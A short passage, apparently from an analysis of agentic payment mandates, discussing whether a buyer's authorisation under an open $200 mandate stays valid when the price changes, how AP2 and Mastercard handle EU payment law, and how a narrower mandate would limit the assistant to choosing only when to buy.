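The rule is supposed to void an authorisation if the amount changes. Under an open mandate with a $200 limit, however, the price could rise from $150 to $199 after the buyer signs, and her signature would still be valid. A bank that took the rule literally would have to ask her again, though a supporter of prior consent could argue that she had already agreed to any price up to $200.

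Neither scheme settles this. AP2 lets a bank, wallet or shop challenge the buyer through existing checks, in which case Ines would have to come back and approve the $199. Mastercard leaves compliance with EU payment law out of its specification and says its references to that law are only informational. A European shop therefore can't conclude from a valid mandate that the payment complies with that law.

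A narrower mandate would avoid part of the problem. Ines could name one shop and set both the minimum and the maximum to $199, so she would see the exact amount and payee when she authenticates. The assistant would decide only when to buy. This would work for fixed-price concert tickets, but not for sneakers that she wants to buy as soon as the price drops far enough.
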